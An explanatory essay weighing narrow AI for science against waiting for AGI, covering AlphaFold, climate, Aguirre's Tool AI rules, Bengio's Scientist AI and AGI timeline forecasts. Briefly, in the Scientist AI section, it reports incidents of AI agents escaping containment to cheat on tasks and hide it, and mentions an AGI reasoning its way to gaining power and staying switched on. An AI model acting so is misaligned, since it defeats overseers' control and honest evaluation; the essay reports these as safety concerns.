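DeepMind began working on protein structure prediction in 2016. Its first AlphaFold led the field in 2018 but, in Kohli's judgement, wasn't accurate enough to be useful to scientists. The team redesigned it, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 essentially solved the problem. Those four years fit the rule if biologists in 2016 expected to wait another eight to twelve. But Kohli is describing the rule after its greatest success. He says his unit has taken on roughly two problems a year for eight or nine years, or 16 to 18 in total, but he doesn't say how many it solved on schedule.

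The rule implies a short horizon. If the field expects to wait five years for a solution, the team must think it can finish in about 20 to 30 months. If the field expects to wait ten, the team has 40 to 60 months. Hassabis thinks AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Most projects that meet Kohli's conditions today would therefore finish before that date or not long after it, so DeepMind can pursue them without assuming that AGI is far away.

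Someone who shares Hassabis's forecast should probably apply the condition about dates more strictly, though. Kohli compares his team with the rest of the field, but AGI could also solve the problem. If the field expects a solution in ten years and DeepMind can find one in four, the project appears to gain six years, but it gains only one if AGI would have solved the problem in five.

The horizon also applies to a scientific result, which may come long before any benefit to patients. Hassabis told Abram that some drugs developed with AlphaFold's help are only now in clinical trials. The conditions also suit a rich laboratory that can choose among the hardest problems in science. A drug for one kind of resistant infection might well fail Kohli's test of being transformative but still be an excellent use of a charity's money.

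### What Hassabis would have done differently

In 2025 Hassabis told The Guardian that, if it had been up to him, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that." He stood by this when Abram quoted it to him in April 2026. He again described the slower route to AGI from his Stanford talk, with narrow systems delivering benefits along the way, and guessed that it might have taken a decade or even two longer.

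The head of one of the main companies trying to build AGI concedes that narrow systems could have done more for science by now.

However, he doesn't concede that narrow AI could replace AGI. The narrow systems in his plan would use general algorithms that researchers developed on the way to AGI, so they depend on that research continuing. He also sees advantages in what actually happened. Progress has been faster, the public can use tools only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, and testing by millions of people exposes faults a company would miss.

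Hassabis's remark about cancer is a guess about what would have happened, and a slower route would also have had drawbacks. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years. AGI would prevent only some of those deaths, and perhaps few of them early on, but a dozen more AlphaFolds would have to do a lot of good to make up for a long delay. Hassabis's stronger reason for going slowly is safety, which doesn't depend on how much the narrow systems achieve.

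### Investments that pay on any timeline

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues consider the uncertainty from a government's point of view. Some people want governments to plan for early AGI because being unprepared would be worse than preparing too soon. The report weighs this against the benefits lost by not spending the money elsewhere, including on "accelerating beneficial applications" of AI. Those losses are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued.

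They recommend spending that does reasonably well whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some quite different technique. Their examples for government are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and ways of tracking trends. They contrast these with policies that make sense only for particular dates, such as waiting to see what happens before helping workers to adjust. Spending on research should also continue whatever people believe about timelines. Research programmes take years to mature and computing infrastructure takes a long time to buy and build, so stopping and starting with every new forecast is expensive.

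The report covers AI policy and doesn't assess projects like an antibiotic search. But a funder can ask the same question about each part of such a project, and would again have reason to choose data over a bespoke model. Measurements of how molecules affect bacteria would help today's models, an AGI in 2030, or human chemists if AI progress stalled.

Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They conclude that work should start immediately and favour whatever can be done quickly. That makes sense for preparations people will need once AGI exists. But a short timeline could equally be a reason not to start a drug search that would finish just after AGI had designed something better.

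They also warn that the case for preparing early can justify almost any amount of spending if pushed far enough. So can the case for investments that are useful whenever AGI comes, because a project can bring a small benefit on any timeline and still be a poor use of the money.

### Climate change and Schmidt's bet

If a cure comes five years late, the harm is roughly five more years of the disease. Delay is worse with climate change, because carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and each year's emissions add to the warming from earlier ones. DSHR's Blog's *1.5C Here We Come* (2024) cites a United Nations estimate that fewer than four more years of emissions at the 2023 level would use up the carbon budget for keeping warming to 1.5°C. Counting from the start of 2024, that budget would run out before the end of 2027. Even if AGI arrives as early as the most optimistic forecasters expect,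 it would have almost no time to help meet that target.

Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, drew a different conclusion at an energy summit in Washington on 1 October 2024. He said that any gains in energy efficiency would be "swamped by the enormous needs" of AI. Presenters asked him whether the world could meet those needs without giving up on conservation, Business Insider reported. He replied that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because the world wasn't organised to do it, and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem" than constrain AI.

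Schmidt would accept higher emissions now in the hope that AI will deal with them later. In one way, this goes further than stopping work on climate change until AGI arrives, which he didn't propose.

The remark drew much criticism. Axios' *AI's race for the planet* (2024) called Schmidt's bet a "species-wide Hail Mary pass" that leaves no time for a second attempt, and warned that the costs of disasters could mount faster than AI's benefits. Gary Marcus, in *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, pointed to Schmidt's large financial stake in AI and questioned whether the technology is valuable enough to justify the bet. Disconnect's *silicon valley is sacrificing the climate for ai* noted that Schmidt funds the think tank that held the summit, and interpreted his remark as an excuse for the industry's rising emissions. Elsayed-Ali (2025) was more hopeful about the technology,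 arguing that AI can help meet climate targets if governments adopt policies that limit its environmental harm.

Schmidt's critics may overestimate how much constraining AI would cut emissions. In its April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency projects that data centres of all kinds will emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 1% of what the world now emits from burning fuel. The more dangerous part of Schmidt's answer is his claim that the targets are already lost, since people could use it to excuse inaction on the other 99%.

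The benefits of today's AI are also fairly modest. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that wide adoption of existing applications, such as controlling heating and ventilation (which can save around 10% of the energy) and choosing better routes for vehicles, could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. The estimate excludes any future AI breakthroughs. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia put the saving at around 5% of emissions, far more than data centres add but much less than the world needs to meet its climate goals. Achieving the whole saving five years earlier would avoid the equivalent of about ten weeks of the world's present emissions from fuel.

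Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate a much higher figure of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from only three sectors. They count all greenhouse gases, converted to the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.

| Sector | Yearly cut by 2035 (billion tonnes) | What AI would have to bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | Better forecasting and grid management that raise the load factor of solar and wind by up to 20% |
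| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | Alternative proteins with 18–50% of the market, instead of 8–14% |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 0.5–0.6 | More shared travel, cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers |

At the top of the range, more than half of the saving comes from people replacing meat and dairy with alternative proteins. That would require AI to help find proteins with better taste and texture, and production costs to fall until the products were as cheap as meat and dairy in every category. This is much harder than fitting better controls to a heating system. Stern and colleagues also leave out rebound effects, in which people use more of something because it has become more efficient.

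Some critics doubt the evidence for all such estimates. The analyst Ketan Joshi examined 154 claims that AI will be good for the climate overall, in a report for several environmental groups. According to Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech’s AI climate hoax* (2026), 26% of the claims cited published academic papers and 36% cited no evidence. Stand.earth, which helped to commission the report, calls the other 74% "unproven". That figure deserves some caution, because a claim can be true without an academic citation and these groups campaign against the growth of data centres.

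Joshi's distinction between older, smaller AI systems and chatbots is more useful here. He found that the benefits came mostly from the older systems, such as those that forecast wind, and found no case in which a chatbot like ChatGPT or Gemini had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. If that is right, the world could have most of the proven benefit without most of the new data centres that Schmidt was defending.

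Climate change is therefore a strong case against waiting for AGI. It is a weaker case for building more narrow AI, because many useful tools already exist and companies are slow to adopt them. The IEA sees "no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption, and its survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier. A government acting on this would train engineers and open up electricity data, but would still need to make most of its emissions cuts by other means.

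### What uncertainty leaves undecided

Uncertainty about AGI's date is a good objection to waiting as a general policy, but it isn't enough to decide which projects to fund, because AGI could also come early. A funder who was sure that AGI was 50 years away could start a ten-year antibiotic search without worrying that AGI would overtake it. The case for the same search is weaker if the funder thinks AGI could take three years or thirty, because it then depends on the chance that AGI comes late, which the funder has to estimate.

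The project's expected benefit also has to justify its cost. Hassabis says that only about 10% of drugs get through all stages of clinical trials. In the example where AGI arrives in 2045, a successful antibiotic from the foundation would spare patients 15 years of waiting, but a one in ten chance of success reduces the expected gain to a year and a half. That may still be well worth paying for, depending on how many people would need the drug and how much the search costs.

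The duty to help people now also doesn't have to involve AI. Many patients with bacterial infections would benefit from existing antibiotics if someone paid to get the drugs to them. A board moved mainly by the suffering of people alive today should compare the search with paying to deliver those drugs.

If the board chooses the search, it need not commit all the money in 2026. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to decide in advance which observable events would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own. Our foundation could similarly pay for two years of bacterial measurements first, and decide whether to build a specialised model after seeing what the general models of 2028 can do with the data.

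## The case for narrow AI for science in place of AGI

The antibiotic funder has so far treated AGI as something to forecast. Some people instead want governments to stop companies from building it, at least until somebody can show how to control it. They want scientists to carry on with AI that falls short of AGI.

Some proponents of narrow AI would rely on collections of single-purpose systems like AlphaFold. Others would build a very general system and make sure it has no goals, which isn't narrow AI in the strict sense.

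### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he takes the letters in AGI to stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means carrying out many-step tasks without much human oversight. Generality means breadth, including tasks for which nobody trained the system. Intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best.

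He thinks people can manage a system that has one or two of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but can only drive. The worst danger, in his view, comes from combining all three at a high level, because such a system could replace people outright and they would have no reliable way to predict or stop it. His proposed rules therefore get stricter as the properties add up:

| Strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
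|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | – | No requirements | No requirements |
| One | AlphaFold (intelligence) | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| Two | MuZero, a game-playing system (generality, intelligence) | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Full AGI | Approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a permanent off switch |
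| Any, above the computing limits | Superintelligence | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Aguirre would still let a company build AGI below the computing limits if it could guarantee that the system was safe, which he thinks nobody can do at present. He would also make developers of such systems liable for any harm, even without proof of fault, with criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases. Developers of narrow, weak or passive systems would face only ordinary liability.

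The limits are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a system. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, which on Aguirre's figures puts it about five million times below the training limit, so the rule would not affect a laboratory that built only models of this kind. However, researchers keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Aguirre cites a study in which it fell 2.5-fold a year for image recognition. At that rate, the requirement would fall to about 1% of its original level in five years, and he accepts that governments might have to keep lowering the limit or replace it.

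He calls what remains "Tool AI", which includes much more than AlphaFold. He would keep general models of roughly human ability, very capable systems that only answer questions, and combinations of both that people can follow and supervise. In one design he suggests, developers spend half their computing budget on general training and half on making the model superhuman in a narrow field. He argues that AI should give better tools to the nuclear physicists and biologists the world already has.

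Aguirre's line was easier to draw in early 2025 than it is now. Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist is fairly general, expert in some areas and able to work alone for long periods. Agents like this may well count as strong in all three properties, especially since Aguirre treats a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it autonomous. A government that adopted his rules in 2026 might therefore have to take some tools away from scientists who already use them.

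### Von Wendt's case for specialised machines

Karl von Wendt is more pessimistic about controlling AGI. In his 2023 essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, he suspects it is impossible to prove that a self-improving AGI will respect human values. He complains that most discussions offer only a choice between an amazing future with an AGI that may destroy humanity and a future without AGI that wastes most of humanity's potential. He thinks narrow AI can provide an amazing future without AGI.

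Von Wendt argues mostly from the history of technology. Cars can't fly, and helicopters are impractical for a trip to the supermarket. Even electricity, which has countless uses, needs separate machines to generate, distribute and use it. Together, these specialised devices have created a world that would seem magical to someone from the 17th century. He expects specialised AI to bring similarly dramatic changes, including cures for most diseases, and thinks AlphaFold is more valuable to humanity than large language models.

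He also thinks narrow systems are safer. A system that predicts protein structures doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so it has no basis for working out that gaining power or staying switched on would help it succeed. He fears that an AGI would work this out.

Von Wendt concedes that an AGI with the right values could do things no collection of narrow systems could, and that building many separate systems might cost more. He also worries that narrow systems could interact in ways that make them together behave like an AGI.

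One reader compared AGI to stem cells, which can turn into any tissue but are especially likely to become cancerous. An adult body keeps about one stem cell for every 150 million specialised cells. The comparison fits von Wendt's idea well, although every body starts as stem cells. Similarly, specialised machines made the modern world, but people with general intelligence decided which machines to build, and von Wendt would leave that decision to people.

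### How Scientist AI would work

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that a system can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and enough freedom to act. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would still be general but would have no goals, and could do almost nothing except answer questions with probabilities.

Scientist AI's training would begin by separating claims from facts. A language model learns to write what people would write, including their lies and mistakes. Scientist AI would instead treat most text as evidence about whoever wrote it. If a paper reported that a molecule kills a certain bacterium, the system would record only that its authors made this claim on this date. It would then have to estimate the probability that the molecule kills the bacterium.

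A component called the world model would then propose theories to explain the data, and weight them by Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true.

Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight. A theory ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight, and can make up the difference only by fitting the data better.

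Suppose the foundation's scientists have a molecule that kills a resistant bacterium, and two theories remain. One, with a weight of 60%, is that the molecule tears open the cell membrane. The other, with 40%, is that it blocks an enzyme. The scientists ask whether the molecule would also kill a mutant with an altered enzyme. The membrane theory implies a 90% chance and the enzyme theory 10%. A second component, the inference machine, would combine them:

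0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

A system that relied only on its best theory would have answered 90%, which is far too confident. In practice there would be too many theories to add up one by one, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average.

Scientists can use the same numbers to choose an experiment. If they test the mutant and it dies, the weight of the membrane theory rises to 93%. If it survives, the weight falls to 14%. On average, the test would remove about half of the uncertainty between the theories, measured in bits, whereas a test for which both theories predict the same result would remove none. Bengio and colleagues would train a generator to suggest experiments more often when they are expected to yield more information. Another copy of the system would screen out dangerous suggestions. People would then run or simulate the experiments and add the results to the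 data.

The system would never receive a reward for what happens in the world, and its designers hope this will keep it from developing goals. They also expect more computing power to make it both safer and more accurate, because its training has a single correct solution and more computation brings the system closer to that solution.

Distillation could produce narrow tools from this general system. Scientist AI would generate training examples about, say, bacterial membranes, and a smaller network would learn from them. The smaller network should have some of the larger one's ability to handle new cases while covering only its own field. Bengio and colleagues think specialised networks may be enough for many investigations.

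Most of this was still a plan in late 2026. Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation to build the system, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported in November 2026 that the work was continuing. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular fields.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since added a proof about the part that assigns probabilities. With a guardrail in place, this predictor could cause serious harm only if it underestimated danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are very rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training favours them. Given those assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one. The guarantee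 doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. For the step that separates claims from facts, the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm.

The project gained much more financial backing in September, when LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to CAD 300 million from Canada and Germany. But its first use may not be in science. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the system as monitoring other companies' models and blocking their harmful actions. The demand for this is understandable given the recent incidents Bengio describes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

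### A goal that nobody can define

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) argues that AGI would be a poor goal even if it were perfectly safe, because people don't agree on what it is. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. The shared term leads people to assume that researchers have the same aim when they may not.

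Because the term "AGI" is vague, claims of progress toward it are hard to test. The vagueness also makes it easier for funding and fashion to determine research goals, as when researchers compete for top scores on benchmarks that poorly reflect how a model performs in use. Decisions about which abilities matter start to look purely technical, and people outside computer science get little say in them, including those affected by the results. A team that promises a system for everything can also put off deciding what the system is for, a problem Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call "generality debt."

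The paper recommends that the field pursue many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people, and that computing power be spread more evenly. Protein structure prediction fits this advice well, because it had a precise question and a public measure of success. Yet the laboratory that solved it had set out to build AGI, so a vague ambition doesn't rule out precise work. The paper would be more persuasive if it compared what researchers have achieved with and without AGI as their aim.

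Disagreement over what counts as AGI is a practical problem for funders, because a board can't sensibly shelve a project until AGI arrives if its members wouldn't agree on whether it had arrived. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that better definitions might help, but doubt that they would end the hype. The board could avoid the term and wait for a specific capability, such as designing a new antibiotic without human help. It might then have much less reason to wait for AGI's other capabilities.

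### Whether tools turn into agents

The best-known objection to relying on tools comes from the writer Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argues that agents will beat tools in the market because a tool's advice has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it. He also thinks agents will become more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to collect, what to compute next and how to adjust its own training should learn faster than one that can't. So even a company that only wants good predictions has a reason to build an agent.

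Events have mostly supported his view. DeepMind's science unit, for example, has moved from specialised models towards agents. An earlier essay, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, predicted that a thousand narrow networks would outperform one AGI with the same computing power. It also claimed that a network that can't form new memories can't carry out a plan in stages, because it couldn't keep track of which steps it had finished. Today's agents get round this by keeping a written record of their work.

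Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favours more autonomous systems, and see global coordination as the only solution. They answer Branwen's point about learning with an experiment generator that selects informative data without being an agent. Their answer on speed is weaker, which matters more in some sciences than in others. If a test on bacteria takes two days, the ten minutes a scientist spends approving it make little difference. But in mathematics or software, where a machine might try thousands of ideas in an hour, waiting for approval would take up most of the time.

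Aguirre hopes that the threat of liability will make agents less attractive to companies. But he admits that a very general and capable system may be hard to build in a way that nobody can easily make autonomous. Scientist AI has this weakness. Its designers explain that a user could keep asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. Nobody could do this with AlphaFold, because it only predicts structures. Branwen's objection is therefore much stronger against general tools than against narrow ones.

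### Problems that nobody knows how to state

The designers of a truly narrow system have to know what to build. AlphaFold's designers knew, but nobody yet knows even what data a model of the cell would need. A system built to answer one question also can't detect that the question was the wrong one to ask.

One reply is that people have always done this part of science themselves. An AGI no more intelligent than a human scientist wouldn't be fundamentally better at it, although thousands of fast copies might be. A far more intelligent system could well be better, but opponents of AGI fear that kind most. Narrow tools would also help a little, by letting researchers test and abandon bad ideas sooner. Still, relying on people means the hardest problems might have to wait for a human insight that could take decades.

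This is less of a problem for the more general proposals. Scientist AI would generate theories in any field, perhaps including theories that no one had considered, and Aguirre would let scientists discuss their ideas with general models about as capable as humans. It is still unclear how good such systems are at finding new questions. For example, the general-purpose model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 was working on a problem that Erdős had already stated.

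### Dangerous tools

Narrow AI can still help someone kill many people. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* points out that an expert who wanted to develop a new biological weapon wouldn't need AGI, only a model that was very capable in biology. Scientific tools are a particular worry because the same knowledge can often be used for both good and harm. For example, a model that predicts which peptides damage human cells can help antibiotic designers avoid those peptides, but a poisoner can use the same predictions to choose one.

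Aguirre more or less concedes this in a footnote, where he writes that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher risk tier even if it is narrow and passive. Regulators would then have to consider a system's subject as well as count its properties. Von Wendt also expects narrow AI to need strict regulation. But he notes that it mostly depends on people to give it problems and apply the results, so governments can control it by controlling those people. He calls this "difficult enough, but probably not impossible".

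Pursuing narrow AI for science in place of AGI would probably mean restricting access to some models, because users can remove the safeguards from openly released ones. Restrictions could hurt groups like those working on neglected diseases, who benefit from AlphaFold's database partly because anyone can use it. Governments might leave protein structures open and restrict models that design viruses, but many cases in between will be harder to decide.

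These dangers mean that a narrow scientific model needs its own safety assessment. They aren't a reason to build AGI instead, because AGI would presumably have as much knowledge of virology as any narrow model and could also act on it.

### The price of delay

Aguirre accepts that curing every disease will take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because humanity can always build AGI later, when almost everyone could still benefit, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. How many people could still benefit depends on the length of the delay. At the death rate that Bostrom uses, fewer than 1% of the people now alive would die during a one-year delay and roughly 15% during a 20-year delay, though AGI wouldn't have saved all of them.

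Narrow AI can reduce the harm of delaying AGI. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and AGI would prevent 90,000 of those deaths. If doctors have no other treatment, each year of delay leads to 90,000 avoidable deaths. If a drug found with narrow AI already prevents 60,000 deaths a year, each year of delay leads to 30,000. Bostrom uses the same logic when he argues that a breakthrough against ageing could justify postponing AGI for a long time.

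People who worry about AGI have a reason to support narrow medical AI even if medicine isn't their main concern, because waiting for AGI becomes easier with each disease that narrow AI helps to treat. Bengio and colleagues also hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits for dangerous systems if safer ones already provide many of the benefits.

Conversely, if narrow tools achieve little, patients and their families will have good reason to oppose a ban on AGI. If Hassabis is right that AGI could arrive within about four years, governments may have to decide on a ban before the drugs researchers are now developing with narrow AI get through clinical trials.

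The antibiotic funder can't bring about a ban on AGI, but if governments held AGI back for 20 years, its drug could help patients for 20 more years before an AGI's drug replaced it. Even if the board thinks a ban is unlikely, it should allow for one when it estimates how long it would have to wait for AGI.

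## When forecasters expect AGI, and how far to trust them

A board estimating its wait for AGI will find forecasts ranging from next year to the second half of the century. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. AI experts surveyed about six months before that update gave a median date of 2050 for a fairly similar system, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

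### The newest forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned that label by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI that anyone can buy. It must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance,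 with a median date of 2047.

The assumption that AGI comes this century makes the dates look earlier than they are. If there is a one in five chance that it doesn't come, the experts' chance of AGI by 2039 is 80% of 25%, or 20%. By 2050 it is 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it combines the medians of two separate answers.)

Forecasters on Metaculus, a site open to anyone, expect AGI much earlier. About 1,900 people have answered its question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and some time after 10 November 2026 their median answer was 15 April 2030. According to a copy of the question on another site, Manifold, a single system must, among other things, reliably pass for human in a two-hour conversation with judges who ask it difficult questions. Manifold's users give an expected year of 2036, but that is an average, which a few very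 late dates can make later.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" beats the best human experts at virtually every task. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, everyone in the group thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed AI down.

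The biggest reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic had given it unusual access to internal evidence. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the better AI may speed up that research further. Cotra (2026) finds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if this compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year.

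Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of turning METR's estimate into a date for the AI researcher. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending the growth in the speedup that staff report from AI gives mid-2028. Among the runs of their own model that matched the estimate, the median date was February 2027.

By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also predicted AGI within five years, according to the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Hassabis's more recent estimate of four years or less points to about the same time. Anthropic's prediction will be the easiest to check. The company forecasts "powerful AI", which Amodei has described as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, by early 2027, now only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting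 AGI by early 2027?* finds this forecast unlikely to come true.

### How much depends on the wording

Metaculus offers a good test of how much definitions matter, because it asks about two kinds of AGI and many of the same people probably answer both questions. The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes the standard as tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy. The system must also be able to explain what it is doing. Around the middle of 2026, Metaculus showed these forecasts side by side:

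| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| One of the tests | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Pass for human in a two-hour conversation with hostile judges |
| 25% chance by | September 2026 | March 2028 |
| 50% chance by | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| 75% chance by | November 2029 | October 2036 |

The harder definition moves the median by just over three years and the date for a 75% chance by almost seven. A newspaper could truthfully report a date from either column as when forecasters expect AGI.

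In surveys of experts, wording has had a far larger effect. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), an essay on a personal website, notes that the median is about 70 years later when the question is about the full automation of all occupations rather than all cognitive tasks. Physical work, which needs robots, could explain some of the difference, but 70 years seems too long for it to explain most of it. It seems more likely that many respondents don't have a settled view and react to the wording. The 2047 median that RAND quotes comes from asking about tasks, so a question about occupations could have produced a much later date.

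However, different definitions don't explain why the AI Futures Project expects AGI sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute. The AI Futures Project is forecasting a machine that beats the best experts at virtually everything, which should be harder to build than one that beats a 90th-percentile professional at most of the job. If the two groups agreed about progress in AI, the AI Futures Project would have the later date.

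The Forecasting Research Institute adds conditions on price and commercial release. It also asks when most of its panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be some years after AGI arrives. Questions about what a panel will conclude can also be confusing. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it had to revise an earlier report because of one such question. These details might explain a difference of a few years, but hardly one of more than twenty.

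The rest is probably a real disagreement about whether AI that does AI research will greatly speed up progress. The institute's panel also answered six months before METR's report came out, so some members would presumably give earlier dates today.

### Forecasts of discoveries

For the antibiotic funder, forecasts of scientific discoveries would be more useful than forecasts of when AI will outperform every lawyer and accountant. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys for Anthropic in which 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected that AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

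*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the work, reports that in August 2026, 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees saw a list of eight tasks, ranging from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They said when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone used it that way. Half of the adults answered for 2027 and the other half for 2030.

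Depending on the question, 12–21% of the public answered "don't know", and the analysis left them out. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. When the pollsters asked a new sample of the public in September, the figure was 44%, up from 39%, the largest change of any item in the survey.

The two groups broadly agreed about what AI can already do, so they differ mainly over how fast it will improve. Staff see unreleased models and use AI all day, which is a good reason to take their 91% seriously. But even if they are right, a Nobel-level discovery about black holes would not help patients with resistant infections. A narrow system has arguably met the Nobel standard already, since AlphaFold earned its makers a Nobel Prize, although people chose the problem and designed the system.

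One Metaculus question closer to the board's concerns is about the annual death rate from infectious diseases five years after AGI. The median forecast is 71 deaths per 100,000 people, or about 6 million deaths a year at the world population Metaculus users expect by then. The middle half of the forecasts runs from 41 to 103 per 100,000. Only 14 people had answered, so the figure deserves little weight. Still, the respondents were interested enough in AGI to forecast its effects, and they seem to expect a substantial need for new antibiotics five years after it arrives.

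### The record since 2020

In early 2020, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in 2050. According to The Decoder, their median then moved to October 2042 and, about a year later, to January 2026. By the end of 2024, the median had slipped to 11 December 2026. January 2026 passed without the question being settled, and by mid-2026 the median had slipped again, to September 2027.

The forecasters of 2020 now look much too pessimistic about AI, and those who later chose January 2026 were too optimistic, though perhaps not by much. A question that requires one system to pass every test can also stay open because nobody has tried a leading model on one of them, such as an old video game.

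Matthew Barnett's Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median forecast of April 2030 in a copy from early 2025 or before. The median was October 2033 in October 2025, and the latest figure is April 2030 again. A foundation that reopened its antibiotic search whenever the median moved later and shelved it whenever the median moved earlier would have changed its mind twice in under two years.

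Individual forecasters have also tended to revise their forecasts in the same direction at about the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks well-known people in the field and finds that they mostly moved their forecasts earlier during 2023 and 2024. In 2025, all but one of those who changed their forecasts moved them later. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

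This is a little worrying, because a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecast will move. Anyone who expects to give an earlier date next month has a reason to give it now. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he thinks people should have adjusted then.

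The AI Futures Project deserves credit for publishing enough detail for others to see where it went wrong. *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, with medians somewhat later. By December 2025, the *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

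The dates came forward again in April, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said they felt "somewhat more confident" in their methods. In November, they learned that METR's estimate implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

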